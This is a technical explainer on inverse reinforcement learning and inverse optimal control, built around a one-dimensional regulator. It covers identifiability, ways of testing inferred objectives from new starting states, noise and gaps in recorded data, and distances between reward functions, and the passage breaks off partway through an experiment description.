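# Do objectives inferred from demonstrations predict behaviour from new starting states, and do they survive noisy and missing data?

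## What is inferred from a demonstration, and what counts as a new start?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring, from recorded behaviour, the reward function that the behaviour serves. Control engineers study the same problem as inverse optimal control (IOC), usually with known equations of motion and a cost to minimise instead of a reward to maximise. The expert is whoever's behaviour is recorded, such as a human driver, or whatever existing controller produced it, and each recorded run is a demonstration. Arora and Doshi (2021), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, keep the name IOC for methods that learn a map from states to actions and need not recover a reward, while Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, treat the two names as synonyms. When the names are used as synonyms, both mean recovering an objective,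 which may be a reward or a cost.

Inferring an objective is attractive because it may predict behaviour in situations the demonstrations don't cover. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a robot that learns to cross a city from an expert's routes. If it copies the expert's turns, it has nothing to copy at an intersection the expert never reached, but if it learns that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, it can plan a route from there. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a practical application, a route-preference model for Google Maps with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million trips. Its developers credit it with a 16–24% improvement in route quality.

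The usual setting is the Markov decision process. At each time step the world is in some state, the expert takes an action, and the dynamics determine the next state or give a probability distribution over possible next states. The state must include everything about the past that is relevant to the future. A car's state, for example, must include speed as well as position, because two cars at the same spot with different speeds end up in different places. A reward function assigns a number to each state and action, and the expert aims for a high total over time, often with later rewards discounted. A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, for every state. The initial-state distribution gives how often runs begin in each state. Reinforcement learning and optimal control derive a policy from an objective, while the inverse problem is to infer the objective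 from a policy or, more often, from a few runs of it.

### The one-dimensional regulator

The smallest problem that shows how an objective produces behaviour, and how the objective can be inferred back from that behaviour, has a single number x as its state, such as a cart's distance from its parking mark. The action u is a displacement, so the next state is x + u. The expert minimises the sum of q x² + u² over an unlimited number of steps. The first term penalises being away from the mark, the second penalises moving, and the weight q > 0 sets their relative importance.

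Write the least total cost from state x as p x². It has to be a multiple of x², because doubling the start doubles every state and action on the best path and so quadruples the cost. The least cost from x is also the cost of the present step plus the least cost from wherever that step leads:

p x² = min over u of [ q x² + u² + p (x + u)² ]

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u + p(x + u) = 0, and so

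u = −k x, with k = p / (1 + p).

The next state is then x / (1 + p). Putting both back into the first equation and cancelling x² leaves p = q + p/(1 + p), and multiplying through by 1 + p gives

p² − q p − q = 0.

The positive root is p = (q + √(q² + 4q)) / 2. Gammelli and colleagues give the discrete-time Riccati equation as the general solution for linear dynamics with quadratic costs (the linear-quadratic regulator, or LQR). When A, B and R in their notation all equal 1, that equation reduces to the same quadratic.

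With q = 1, this gives p = 1.618 and k = 0.618, so each step leaves 0.382 of the distance. A run from x = 1 goes through 0.382, 0.146 and 0.056. An expert with q = 4, who cares more about being on the mark, has k = 0.828, so each step leaves 0.172.

The way back is short. One exact record of a state other than zero and the action taken there gives k = −u/x. From k = p/(1 + p) it follows that p = k/(1 − k), and the quadratic then gives

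q = p² / (1 + p) = k² / (1 − k).

An analyst who sees the cart move from x = 1 to x = 0.382 computes k = 0.618 and q = 1. The analyst could not have inferred q from a record at x = 0, because the cart stays there whatever q is.

### Why the answer is not unique

That recovery depends on setting the weight on u² to 1 before seeing the data. A cost a x² + b u² produces the same actions for every positive pair a, b with the same ratio, so the actions alone cannot determine both weights. Setting b = 1 fixes the scale, just as Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2026) fix the overall scale of the action weights in *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems*.

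The scale of a and b is harmless unless both are zero. Every action then scores the same, so all of them are optimal, including the recorded ones. Arora and Doshi credit Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell with first noticing that a reward of zero everywhere explains any demonstration. Zero is thus a compatible objective, meaning one under which the assumed model of the expert predicts the demonstrated behaviour. But it can't predict behaviour from a new starting state, because it fits every possible move equally well.

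Ruling out zero by assumption does not help much in larger problems. With 10 states and 3 actions in each, a reward function has 30 free numbers, but even a complete policy with exact choice probabilities supplies only 20, because the probabilities in each state sum to one. Rawat and Rust use counts of this kind to show that behaviour alone cannot determine the reward. Families of rewards related by reward shaping also produce the same policy. An objective is identifiable when only one candidate fits the data, up to harmless changes such as scale. Identifying it requires assumptions about its form and about how the expert chooses.

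### Exact optimality and maximum entropy

One family of methods assumes that the expert optimises exactly, writes down the equations that any optimal run must satisfy, and looks for a cost that makes the recorded run satisfy them. In the regulator the equation is easy to find. Hold every position fixed except one, x_t, and nudge it. Only three terms of the total cost change: q x_t², the cost of the move into x_t, and the cost of the move out of it. On an optimal run the nudge has no first-order effect, which requires

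q x_t = u_t − u_{t−1}.

The run starting from 1 has u₀ = −0.618, u₁ = −0.236 and x₁ = 0.382, so the analyst can calculate q = 0.382/0.382 = 1 without solving the control problem.

Jin and colleagues study an expert who, at every step, solves a control problem over a fixed number of steps, takes only the first planned action, and replans from the next state. The record contains the states and those first actions, but not the rest of each plan. A cost function therefore counts as compatible if, for every recorded state, the recorded action can be extended to a full plan that satisfies the optimality equations. Because their cost functions are strictly convex in the planned actions, only the optimal plan satisfies these equations, so the test accepts exactly the cost functions that reproduce the recorded actions. They caution that reproducing these actions does not by itself guarantee the right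 objective or the right action in other states.

Real experts wobble, and then no cost other than zero may satisfy all the equations at once. The maximum-entropy model of Brian Ziebart and colleagues builds the wobble in. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, w·φ(s, a), where a feature might be the length of a road or the number of stop signs on it. Many probability distributions over trajectories have the same average feature totals as the demonstrations. The model picks the one with the greatest entropy, that is, the most spread-out distribution that still matches those averages. As Arora and Doshi set out, the solution has an exponential form:

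Pr(τ) = exp( Σ w·φ(s, a) ) / Z(w)

The sum runs along the trajectory τ, and Z(w) makes the probabilities add up to one. If one trajectory's total reward is 1 higher than another's, it is about 2.7 times as likely. The analyst chooses the weights w that make the demonstrations most probable.

Under the exponential model, zero reward no longer explains every demonstration. It makes all trajectories of a given length from a given start equally likely, which a few purposeful demonstrations will refute. The scale of the reward also matters now, since doubling all the weights makes the expert more consistent. In the regulator, let the probability density of a run be proportional to exp(−cost/σ), where a larger σ means a less consistent expert. Over a long horizon, the action then follows a normal distribution with mean −k x, as before, and variance σ / (2(1 + p)). For q = 1 and σ = 0.1, the standard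 deviation is 0.14 from every state, which is a slight disturbance for a cart at 10 but a large one for a cart at 0.1.

When the dynamics are random, the trajectory formula can treat lucky outcomes as the expert's choice, even though no choice could have secured them. Ziebart's later version, which maximises causal entropy, lets each action depend on the states and actions so far but not on later ones. For single choices, this gives the softmax rule, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/σ), where Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and following the model from then on. As σ approaches zero, the expert becomes an exact optimiser, and as σ grows, the choices become uniformly random.

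Rudolf Kalman posed the control version of the problem in 1964, when he asked which linear feedback laws are optimal for some quadratic cost. Ng and Russell gave machine learning its first algorithms for the problem in 2000. Their method takes the expert's whole policy as input and uses a linear program to find a reward that makes the policy optimal, preferring rewards under which the expert's action beats the next-best action by a wide margin. In 2004 Pieter Abbeel and Ng stopped trying to find the true reward and looked instead for a policy whose expected feature totals match the expert's. If the reward is linear in the features, with a weight vector of length at most 1, a mismatch of at most ε in the feature totals means a loss of at most ε in value. Ziebart and colleagues published the maximum-entropy model in 2008. Economists had separately reached nearly the same mathematics. Rawat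 and Rust trace softmax choice in dynamic problems to Rust's 1987 work, in which the decision-maker optimises exactly and the apparent randomness comes from things the observer cannot see.

### A new start, and changes that are something else

A new start is an initial state from which no demonstration exists, while the dynamics and the expert's true objective stay the same. Jin and colleagues call an inferred cost generalisable at a state if it yields the expert's own first action there, under the same dynamics and planning horizon. Arora and Doshi use "generalisation" more broadly, for extrapolation to unobserved states and actions as well as to runs that start from different states.

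Suppose every demonstration of the regulator began at x = 1, and the cart now stands at −3. With q = 1, the predicted first move is 1.854, which takes the cart to −1.146, and the second move takes it to −0.438. A start at 0.382 is barely new, because the run from 1 already passed through that point, and an expert whose policy depends only on the state would repeat the rest of that run. The hard cases are starts off the recorded paths. Even those are easy for the regulator, since the single number k fixes the action everywhere and the analyst could predict from −3 without computing q. In a problem with thousands of states, the policy is a long table, demonstrations fill in only the rows for the states they visit, and the objective is the only link between those rows and the empty ones.

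A change in the initial-state distribution can introduce new starting states or only change how often the old ones occur. The difference matters for guarantees such as Abbeel and Ng's, because expected feature totals depend on where a run begins. Gammelli and colleagues therefore state the bound for policies that match the expert's features from every state. If a policy is only known to match them from the demonstrated starts, the bound does not cover other starts.

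Three other changes often go under the same heading of generalisation and ask for more, or for something different.

- **Changed dynamics.** Give the cart a motor twice as strong, so that the next state is x + 2u, and keep q = 1. The optimal gain k drops from 0.618 to 0.414. Anyone who carried over the old rule would overshoot the mark. Rawat and Rust warn that rewards which fit the old behaviour equally well can predict different behaviour once the dynamics change, so success from new starts is no evidence of success here.
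- **Changed goal.** Move the parking mark to 5. The expert now minimises q(x − 5)² + u², and no number of runs towards 0 could have told the analyst where the new mark would be, although the weight q may well carry over.
- **Changed planning horizon.** Let the expert look a fixed number of steps ahead and pay for the state that each move reaches. With q = 1, an expert who looks one step ahead has k = 0.5, and one who looks two steps ahead has k = 0.6. The objective is the same in both cases and the behaviour differs. Jin and colleagues hold the horizon fixed in their definition, though their simulations vary it too.

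### Four defects in the data

So far, we have assumed that the record is exact and complete. The formal problem statement usually makes the same assumption. For example, Arora and Doshi's 2018 preprint, *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumes perfectly observed trajectories and treats "inaccurate and incomplete perception" as an extension. That phrase covers several different problems, most of which we can distinguish using the regulator. The table shows the recorded positions for a run from x = 1 with q = 1.

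| Record | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1 | 0.382 | 0.146 | 0.056 |
| Observation noise at step 1 | 1 | 0.450 | 0.146 | 0.056 |
| Expert error in the first move | 1 | 0.450 | 0.172 | 0.066 |
| Gap at steps 1 and 2 | 1 | – | – | 0.056 |

Observation noise is error in the recording. The cart was at 0.382 and the expert acted on that position, so the wrong log entry does not affect later positions. Expert error occurs when the expert's own choice departs from the optimum. In the third row, the expert moved 0.550 where 0.618 was best, so the cart stopped at 0.450, and every later position follows from there. The two records agree up to step 1, so an analyst with only two positions cannot tell them apart. They still need different treatment, because noise in the recorded state biases the inferred q even when data are plentiful, whereas the maximum-entropy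 model allows for deviations that the expert actually made.

A gap is a run of time steps in which nothing is recorded, for example while the expert is behind a wall. A hidden variable is a component of the state that the sensors never record. The regulator's state has only one component, so it has no hidden variables, but a cart with momentum would have two components, position and velocity, and a camera log might record only position. Gammelli and colleagues mention a robot whose satellite receiver measures its position but not its heading. They describe such sensors with an observation equation, y = h(x, u), which gives the measurement y as a function of the state x and the action u and may leave out part of the state.

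An expert can seem to make errors when the data omit a variable that affects the expert's choices. For example, the right action for a cart depends on its velocity as well as its position, so an expert can seem inconsistent in a log that records only positions. Rawat and Rust base the econometric approach on this difference in information. The decision-maker sees the full state and follows a deterministic optimal rule, but the observer sees only part of the state, so the choices look probabilistic. In their model, the hidden part is a random shock to the payoffs, drawn independently each period given the observed state. Velocity, however, persists from one step to the next, so a model that treats its effects as independent errors at each step misdescribes the expert.

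## How can one test whether an inferred objective works from a new start?

An inferred objective predicts nothing until someone solves the control problem with it. A test of new starts therefore has to include that solving step:

1. Divide the starting states into training starts and held-out starts, keeping the dynamics and the expert's objective fixed.
2. Infer the objective from demonstrations that begin at the training starts.
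3. Freeze the objective and discard any policy that the inference method trained along the way.
4. Solve the control problem from scratch with the frozen objective, and run the resulting policy from each held-out start.
5. Run the expert from the same starts, or use recordings withheld from step 2, and measure the difference.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives a three-state example that shows why the test needs new starting states. A user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B last. If the agent can reach A from its starting state, both rankings lead it there, so its behaviour doesn't reveal the mistake. If it can reach only B and C, the learned reward leads it to C, the user's last choice.

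Step 3 matters because many methods alternate between adjusting the reward and training a policy on it, and that policy can perform well even when a new policy trained on the same reward would not. Gleave and colleagues tested one such method, adversarial IRL, in a maze where a point mass must go round a wall. The policy trained alongside the reward scored −5.43 under the true reward, close to the −5.19 of a policy trained on the true reward. A fresh policy trained on the frozen learned reward scored −27.3. They suggest that the learned reward was reasonable for the moves the original policy made, but not for the different moves a policy makes when it starts from scratch.

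McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, found a similar failure in rewards learned from preferences between pairs of trajectory segments. In a simulated running task, giving the original policy more training raised its true return but lowered the true return of new policies trained on the learned reward. They learned the reward ten times and trained five new policies on each learned reward, to separate the effect of chance in learning the reward from its effect in retraining.

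A low score after step 4 can also mean that the solver failed. The regulator has a formula for the solution, but reinforcement learning may stop well short of the optimum. To check for this, one can train another policy on the true reward with the same algorithm and budget, as Gleave and colleagues did. The budget can also change the result. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that policies retrained on repaired rewards with new random seeds were near-optimal in traffic, glucose-monitoring and pandemic simulations. In the glucose task, however, performance deteriorated when training ran much longer than during the repair.

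### Measures of behaviour

Let θ* be the true parameters of the objective and θ̂ the inferred ones. A hat marks anything derived from θ̂, and a star marks the expert's behaviour.

| Measure | Formula | Needs the true objective? |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter error | ‖θ̂ − θ*‖ | Yes |
| First-action error at start x | ‖û₀(x) − u*₀(x)‖ | No, if the expert's action is on record |
| Trajectory error over T steps | √( (1/T) Σ ‖x̂_t − x*_t‖² ) | No, if the expert's run is on record |
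| Regret from start x | J(π̂, x) − J(π*, x), where J is the true total cost | Yes |
| Held-out log-likelihood | (1/N) Σ log P(u_t given x_t; θ̂) | No |

These measures can disagree even in the regulator. Suppose the true cost is x² + u², the held-out start is −3, and two methods have returned different costs. The log-likelihood column gives the expected loss on the first action, relative to the true cost, under the maximum-entropy model with σ = 0.1.

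| Inferred cost | Parameter error | First-action error | Trajectory error, 3 steps | Regret | Log-likelihood lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x² + 2u² | 1.41 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| x² + 0.5u² | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 2.21 |

The doubled cost predicts an optimal expert's behaviour exactly, even though its parameter error is nearly three times that of its rival. Fixing the weight on u² at 1 before comparing removes this anomaly, but parameter error still predicts behaviour poorly. Raising q from 4 to 5 changes the gain k only from 0.828 to 0.854, while raising q from 0 to 0.01 changes k from 0 to 0.095, which is enough for a cart that would never have moved to eventually reach the mark.

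First-action error, which Jin and colleagues use as their generalisation error, measures only the first move. For x² + 0.5u², the gap in position shrinks from 0.34 after one step to 0.22 after two and 0.11 after three, because both carts approach the mark. In an unstable system, a small first error can grow. Trajectory error includes that growth, but it also counts harmless differences as error. If an obstacle lies straight ahead and passing it on either side is equally good under the objective, two optimal runs can be far apart.

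Arora and Doshi describe a simpler score, the percentage of demonstrated state-action pairs on which the learned and true policies agree. They also point out that one wrong action hardly changes the result of a state-by-state comparison, even if the whole task depends on that action.

Regret weights mistakes by their consequences. In the second row, the first move is 18% too large, but the total cost rises only 2.3%, from 14.56 to 14.89, because the cost is nearly flat around its minimum. Low regret is what matters for a robot that acts on the expert's behalf, but a car that must predict where a pedestrian will step also needs the predicted movement to be accurate.

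Averaging regret over starting states can hide a large loss from one of them. A policy that loses 10 from one start in a hundred and nothing from the others has a mean regret of only 0.1. Arora and Doshi recommend the inverse learning error, ‖V^π* − V^π̂‖, which compares the values of the optimal policy π* and the learned policy π̂ across all states under the true reward. With the maximum norm, this error is the largest difference in value at any state.

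Log-likelihood can be computed without knowing the true objective, but it depends on both whether the model predicts the right average action and whether it predicts the right amount of variation around that average. The doubled cost predicts the average action perfectly but still lowers the log-likelihood by 0.15 per action, because it makes the model predict too little variation. Log-likelihood also has no natural threshold for a good score, so it is useful mainly for comparing methods on the same held-out runs.

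### Distances between rewards

One can also compare the inferred reward with the true one directly, without training a policy. Subtracting one from the other does not work. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that a reward and a large multiple of it differ greatly but rank all policies the same way, while a tiny reward and its negative differ only slightly but rank policies in opposite order.

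Gleave and colleagues proposed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which removes two harmless differences before comparing. One is scale. The other is reward shaping of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is any function of the state and γ is the discount factor. EPIC removes shaping by converting each reward R to a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

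Here S, S′ and A are independent random states and actions from distributions that the analyst chooses. The distance is then

D = √( (1 − ρ) / 2 ),

where ρ is the correlation between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of transitions, the coverage distribution. D is 0 for equivalent rewards and at most 1.

For the regulator with γ = 1, the standard form turns −(q x² + b u²) into −(q x′² + b u²) plus a constant, where x′ is the next state. In this form, the doubled cost is at distance 0 from the true cost. If u and x′ are independent standard normal variables, the correlation for x² + 0.5u² is 0.949 and the distance is 0.16.

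A small EPIC distance limits regret, with a guarantee of the form

regret ≤ 16 K ‖R‖₂ D / (1 − γ).

The constant K is large when the optimal policies make transitions that the coverage distribution rarely includes, as can happen from a new start. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage, identical to the true one except for a more rewarding false goal on the far side of the maze wall. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017 with coverage from random actions and 0.00005 with coverage from the expert, but 0.397 with a mixture of the two. Policies trained on Mirage scored about −30, a complete failure that an analyst measuring the distance only along expert runs would have missed.

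In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) raise a different objection, that EPIC's standard form evaluates a learned reward outside its training distribution, where its values are unreliable. Their distance measure, DARD, uses the environment's dynamics.

STARC, short for standardised reward comparison, is a family of distances that also use the dynamics. One member starts from

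c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[ R(s, a, S′) − V^π(s) + γV^π(S′) ],

where the dynamics generate S′ and V^π is the value under R of some fixed policy π. The analyst divides c(R) by its size and measures the distance between the results. Skalse and colleagues prove that this distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies alike, and that it bounds the worst-case regret from both above and below. Over 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random problems, it had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, against 0.778 for EPIC. Estimating it from samples is harder. In a continuous reaching task, two equivalent rewards came out about 0.90 apart, although the estimates still put the tested rewards in the expected order.

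EPIC and STARC distances both test more than is needed to predict behaviour from a new start. Gleave and colleagues compare two grid-world rewards, Path and Cliff, that share an optimal policy as long as moves never slip. The EPIC distance between them is 0.27, but no new start would reveal the difference if the dynamics stayed the same. Like EPIC, STARC compares how rewards rank every policy, including bad ones that nobody would use. A small distance is therefore good evidence for an inferred reward, but a large one does not prove that its predictions fail.

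### Simulated experts and recorded people

In a simulation, the experimenter chooses the true objective, so every measure above can be computed. The experimenter can also run the simulated expert from any starting state, without sensor noise, as often as the test requires.

Recordings of people do not include the true objective, so the analyst cannot compute parameter error, regret or distance from the true reward. For this reason, Arora and Doshi regard inverse learning error as a tool for the development stage. The analyst can still compare predicted actions and trajectories with what people did from withheld starts, and can compute log-likelihood. The same driver may also behave differently on two runs from the same start, and no single prediction can match both. Repeated runs therefore show how much error to expect even from a perfect objective.

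Gleave and colleagues suggest a partial substitute, a proxy reward learned from a much larger set of human data. If the proxy is within ε of the true reward, an inferred reward's distance from the true reward is at most ε more than its distance from the proxy. With human data, though, ε is unknown.

Tests in simulation can also overstate how well an inference method works, because the simulated expert often follows the model that the method assumes. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point to observable differences between human data and data generated from the standard assumptions.

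### Designs that do not test new starts

Several common experiments resemble the procedure above but answer another question.

- *Withholding runs without withholding starts.* Arora and Doshi mention withheld demonstrations as a way to evaluate generalisation, but these test new starts only if they begin somewhere new. Every exact run of the regulator from x = 1 is identical, so a lookup table would score perfectly on a withheld one. Starting at 0.382, a point on the recorded path, is no better.
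- *Running the policy trained during inference.* This measures how well that policy imitates the expert and can hide a bad reward, as it would have done in the maze.
- *Scoring the fit to noisy data.* Take the noisy regulator record 1, 0.450, 0.146, 0.056, whose true cost has q = 1. The weight that fits it best is q ≈ 0.81, which leaves less than half the squared position error of the true cost. The wrong objective wins because it partly reproduces the sensor's mistake.
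- *Changing the problem along with the start.* Gleave and colleagues' second maze moves the wall, which changes the dynamics. A failure there need not come from the starting state.

*Cost Inference for Feedback Dynamic Games from Noisy Partial State Observations* (Li, Chiu and colleagues, 2023) avoids the noise problem in simulated driving by reporting three distances. It measures how far the predicted run is from the noisy data, how far that same run is from the true trajectory, and how far predictions from random new starts are from the truth.

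### Two baselines

A good score from new starts does not show that inferring an objective was worth the trouble. The first comparison should be direct imitation, which fits a map from states to actions and skips the objective. For a linear expert, least squares is enough, and in the regulator it gives

k̂ = −Σ u_t x_t / Σ x_t².

Since k alone predicts the regulator's moves from every start, an experiment on this problem could show an advantage for the objective only if something besides the start changed. Jin and colleagues used this baseline and changed the planning horizon.

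The other baseline infers an objective under a deliberately wrong model of the expert. Jin and colleagues' expert replanned at every step, but they treated eight of its actions as if they came from one fixed plan. Li and colleagues' simulated drivers reacted to the current state, but the baseline assumed that each driver commits to a whole sequence of moves in advance. If the right and wrong models predict equally well from the chosen starts, those starts cannot be used to distinguish between them.

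Predictions from a new start can be correct even when the wrong model yields the wrong objective. Suppose an analyst of the regulator assumes that the expert looks only one step ahead and is penalised for the state reached. That expert has k = q/(1 + q), so the observed k of 0.618 implies q = 1.618 instead of 1. Solving again with the same one-step lookahead returns k = 0.618, so every prediction is correct.

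### Separating noise from gaps

To find out what each defect does, the experimenter should begin with exact, complete records and vary one defect at a time. One sweep raises the noise with no gap, another lengthens the gap with no noise, and a third combines them. All three should use the same expert runs and held-out starts. If E is the prediction error, the quantity

E(noise, gap) − E(noise only) − E(gap only) + E(neither)

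is zero when the two effects simply add up, and positive when each makes the other worse.

Li and colleagues tested ten noise levels, with ten noisy recordings at each, under two conditions. In one, the recordings were complete, and in the other, they lacked steps 11 to 19 of 40 and omitted both cars' velocities throughout. Because the gap and the missing velocities always occurred together, we can't tell from this comparison how much damage each caused. Two more conditions, one with only the gap and one with only the missing velocities, would have separated their effects.

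A noise level is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the signal. In a run that starts from 1, a standard deviation of 0.05 is 5% of the regulator's initial position but about 90% of its position three steps later. Jin and colleagues scale their action noise to the root-mean-square size of the exact actions, which makes noise levels comparable across tasks.

The position of a gap matters as much as its length. A gap at steps 1 and 2 hides positions where the cart is still well away from the mark, while a gap at steps 8 and 9 hides positions smaller than 0.001. Tests that vary the gap's length should therefore keep its first step fixed, and separate tests should vary its position. As a further control, deleting the same number of steps at scattered times separates the effect of a long gap from the effect of having fewer measurements.

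## When do demonstrations fix behaviour from a new start in a linear system?

Demonstrations can determine what an expert will do from a new start even when they don't determine the objective. Jin and colleagues identify the starts for which this is true when the dynamics are linear and the costs are quadratic. As in the first section, their expert plans T steps ahead and replans after every action. Engineers use this method, called receding-horizon control, because replanning lets the controller adapt as conditions change.

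For the regulator, this differs from carrying out a single plan. With q = 1 and a penalty on the state that each move reaches, the best two-step plan from x = 1 is to move −0.6 and then −0.2. The controller makes the first move, which takes the cart to 0.4. It then computes a new two-step plan from 0.4 and moves −0.24, so the record contains −0.24 instead of the originally planned −0.2.

### Why the first action is affine in the state

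Let the state have n components and the action m, with dynamics x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t for known matrices A and B. Each planned step costs

½ xᵀQx + ½ uᵀRu + cᵀx + dᵀu,

where x is the state that the action u leads to. The matrices Q and R hold the quadratic weights, and the vectors c and d hold the linear terms, which appear when, for example, the target is somewhere other than zero. Q never makes a state's quadratic cost negative, and R makes every nonzero action costly, so there is exactly one best plan.

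Now stack the T planned actions into one long vector U and the T states they lead to into another, X. Because the dynamics are linear, X = 𝒜x + ℬU, where x is the current state and the matrices 𝒜 and ℬ depend only on A, B and T. Substituting this into the total cost leaves a quadratic function of U. Its derivative is zero when

(R̄ + ℬᵀQ̄ℬ) U = −ℬᵀQ̄𝒜 x − (ℬᵀc̄ + d̄),

where a bar means that the weight is repeated for each of the T steps. The matrix on the left does not depend on x, and it is invertible because of R. The whole plan is therefore a fixed matrix times x plus a fixed vector, and so is its first action:

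u = M x + b.

A linear function plus a constant is called affine. M is the gain and b is the offset. For the two-step regulator, solving 3u₀ + u₁ = −2x and u₀ + 2u₁ = −x gives u₀ = −0.6x. Here b is zero because the cost has no linear terms. Moving the parking mark to 5 adds a linear term and changes the rule to u = −0.6x + 3.

### Exact prediction on the affine hull

Suppose that an inferred objective reproduces every recorded action, and let M̂ and b̂ be its gain and offset. If M* and b* are the expert's, the error in the predicted first action from state x is

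e(x) = (M̂ − M*) x + (b̂ − b*).

This error is zero at each of the K recorded states x₀, …, x_{K−1}. It is also zero at any weighted sum of them, x = Σ μᵢxᵢ, whose weights add up to one, because e is affine and so e(x) = Σ μᵢe(xᵢ) = 0. The prediction is therefore exact at all of these states.

The states one can build this way form the affine hull of the recorded states. The hull of two points is the line through them, and the hull of three points not on a line is a plane. Weights can be negative, so the hull extends far beyond the recorded states. If the cost has no linear terms, both offsets are zero and the weights no longer need to add up to one. Exact prediction then extends to the linear span, which also includes the origin. In one dimension, the span of a single nonzero state is the entire line, so one record was enough to predict the regulator's action everywhere.

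Outside the hull, the error has a limit. Since e(x₀) = 0, subtracting it gives e(x) = (M̂ − M*)(x − x₀). Split x − x₀ into a part that runs along the hull and a part z at right angles to it. The two gains agree on the part along the hull, because the error is zero everywhere there. Only z is left:

‖e(x)‖ = ‖(M̂ − M*) z‖ ≤ ‖M̂ − M*‖ · ‖z‖.

The length of z is the distance from x to the hull, and ‖M̂ − M*‖ is the largest factor by which the gain difference can stretch a vector. So the error grows at most in proportion to the distance from the hull, however far the new start is from the recorded states.

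The result covers only the first action, and an exact first action can still lead to a state outside the hull. For a single recorded run, if the state after the last recorded action also lies in the hull, the expert's rule keeps every run that starts in the hull inside it, so the prediction is exact for the whole run.

### An unvisited direction

Two of the regulators from the first section, placed side by side, form a system with state (x₁, x₂), action (u₁, u₂) and cost q₁x₁² + q₂x₂² + u₁² + u₂². The planning horizon is infinite, but the argument still applies because it needs only an affine rule. Suppose both true weights are 1. A demonstration from (1, 0) then goes through (0.382, 0) and (0.146, 0). The second cart stays on its mark (x₂ = 0) throughout, so the demonstration is the same whatever q₂ is.

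Suppose the analyst chooses q₂ = 0.1. From (0, 1), the inferred objective predicts a first move of −0.270 for the second cart, while the expert moves −0.618. This start is at distance 1 from the first axis and the gains differ by 0.348, so the error bound is 0.348, which equals the actual error. From (−3, 0), the prediction is exact. From (5, 0.1), which is much further from any recorded state, the error is only 0.035.

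The mistake at (0, 1) also persists after the first move. The expert's second cart goes through 0.382, 0.146 and 0.056, while the predicted one goes through 0.730, 0.533 and 0.389. The gap between them widens to 0.387 at the second step, then starts to close. Acting on the inferred objective would give a robot a total cost of 2.30 instead of 1.62.

The analyst does not know the true gain and so can't compute the bound directly, but the form of the problem sometimes gives a worst case. For example, the second cart's k lies between 0 and 1 for any q₂ ≥ 0, so its first move from (0, 1) is between 0 and −1. Further runs along the first axis would not narrow that range.

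Knowledge of the cost's form can make up for missing coverage. A run from (1, 1) stays on the diagonal, because both carts cover the same fraction of their distance at each step, so the hull is again just a line. But if the analyst knows that the cost has no cross term x₁x₂, the two components of the first action give both weights, and so the action everywhere. Without that knowledge, the cost

0.55x₁² + 0.9x₁x₂ + 0.55x₂² + u₁² + u₂²

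fits the run equally well. Its state penalty equals the true one along the diagonal but is only a tenth of it along the direction (1, −1). From (1, −1), it predicts (−0.270, 0.270) instead of (−0.618, 0.618). The hull result is a guarantee for any quadratic cost, and a narrower family of costs can allow exact prediction over a larger region.

### Counting unknowns and observations

Identifying the objective itself has further requirements. Let p be the number of unknown parameters in the objective after fixing its scale. Each observed action supplies m numbers, so p cannot exceed Km with K observations. Even if the experiment is repeated, p also cannot exceed m(n + 1), or mn if the cost has no linear terms, because all the actions come from the same rule u = Mx + b, which contains only that many numbers.

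For a single state and a single action, demonstrations determine at most two numbers, the slope and the offset. No amount of data will let an analyst recover three unknowns, such as the quadratic weight on the state and the linear weights on the state and action. Linear terms can help, though, if the analyst already knows how they depend on the quadratic weights, because the offset may then supply up to m more equations without adding unknowns.

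Meeting both limits is necessary but not sufficient to identify the objective. Two records from the run starting at (1, 0) supply four numbers, the rule for two regulators also has four, and only two weights are unknown, yet q₂ is still undetermined. To check whether the objective is identifiable, Jin and colleagues solve the equations of their compatibility test for the objective and the unrecorded actions together. If this polynomial system has finitely many solutions, software can list them. The objective is identifiable when only one admissible objective appears among those solutions.

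With exact data, a new observation adds no information if its state lies in the affine hull of the earlier states, or in their span when there are no linear terms. Every objective that fits the earlier actions already predicts the new action, so the set of compatible objectives stays the same. At most n + 1 observations can therefore be informative, or n without linear terms. Jin and colleagues advise collecting new data outside the current hull and note that the analyst can drop redundant observations from the equations. This advice assumes exact data, since repeated observations can help average out noise.

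When Q and R are known and only the linear terms are missing, a single observation is enough to predict the first action from any state. The analyst already knows M, so one recorded pair (x, u) gives b = u − Mx. Further observations add nothing, whichever states they come from. If both c and d are unknown, the objective is still not identifiable, because the m numbers in b cannot determine n + m unknowns.

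For example, an expert who looks one step ahead and minimises (x + u − 5)² + u² has a target of 5. Another minimises (x + u)² + u² − 10u, so it has a target of 0 but is rewarded for moving forward. Both choose u = (5 − x)/2 from every state. If they looked two steps ahead, the first would initially move 2.4 from x = 1 and the second 0.4. Objectives that produce the same behaviour from every start can therefore produce different behaviour when the planning horizon changes.

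### The experiment with shorter horizons

Jin and colleagues test prediction on a cart with momentum, with state (position, velocity) and an acceleration as its action. The true weights are

Q* = [2, 0.25; 0.25, 0.8] and R = 0.05,

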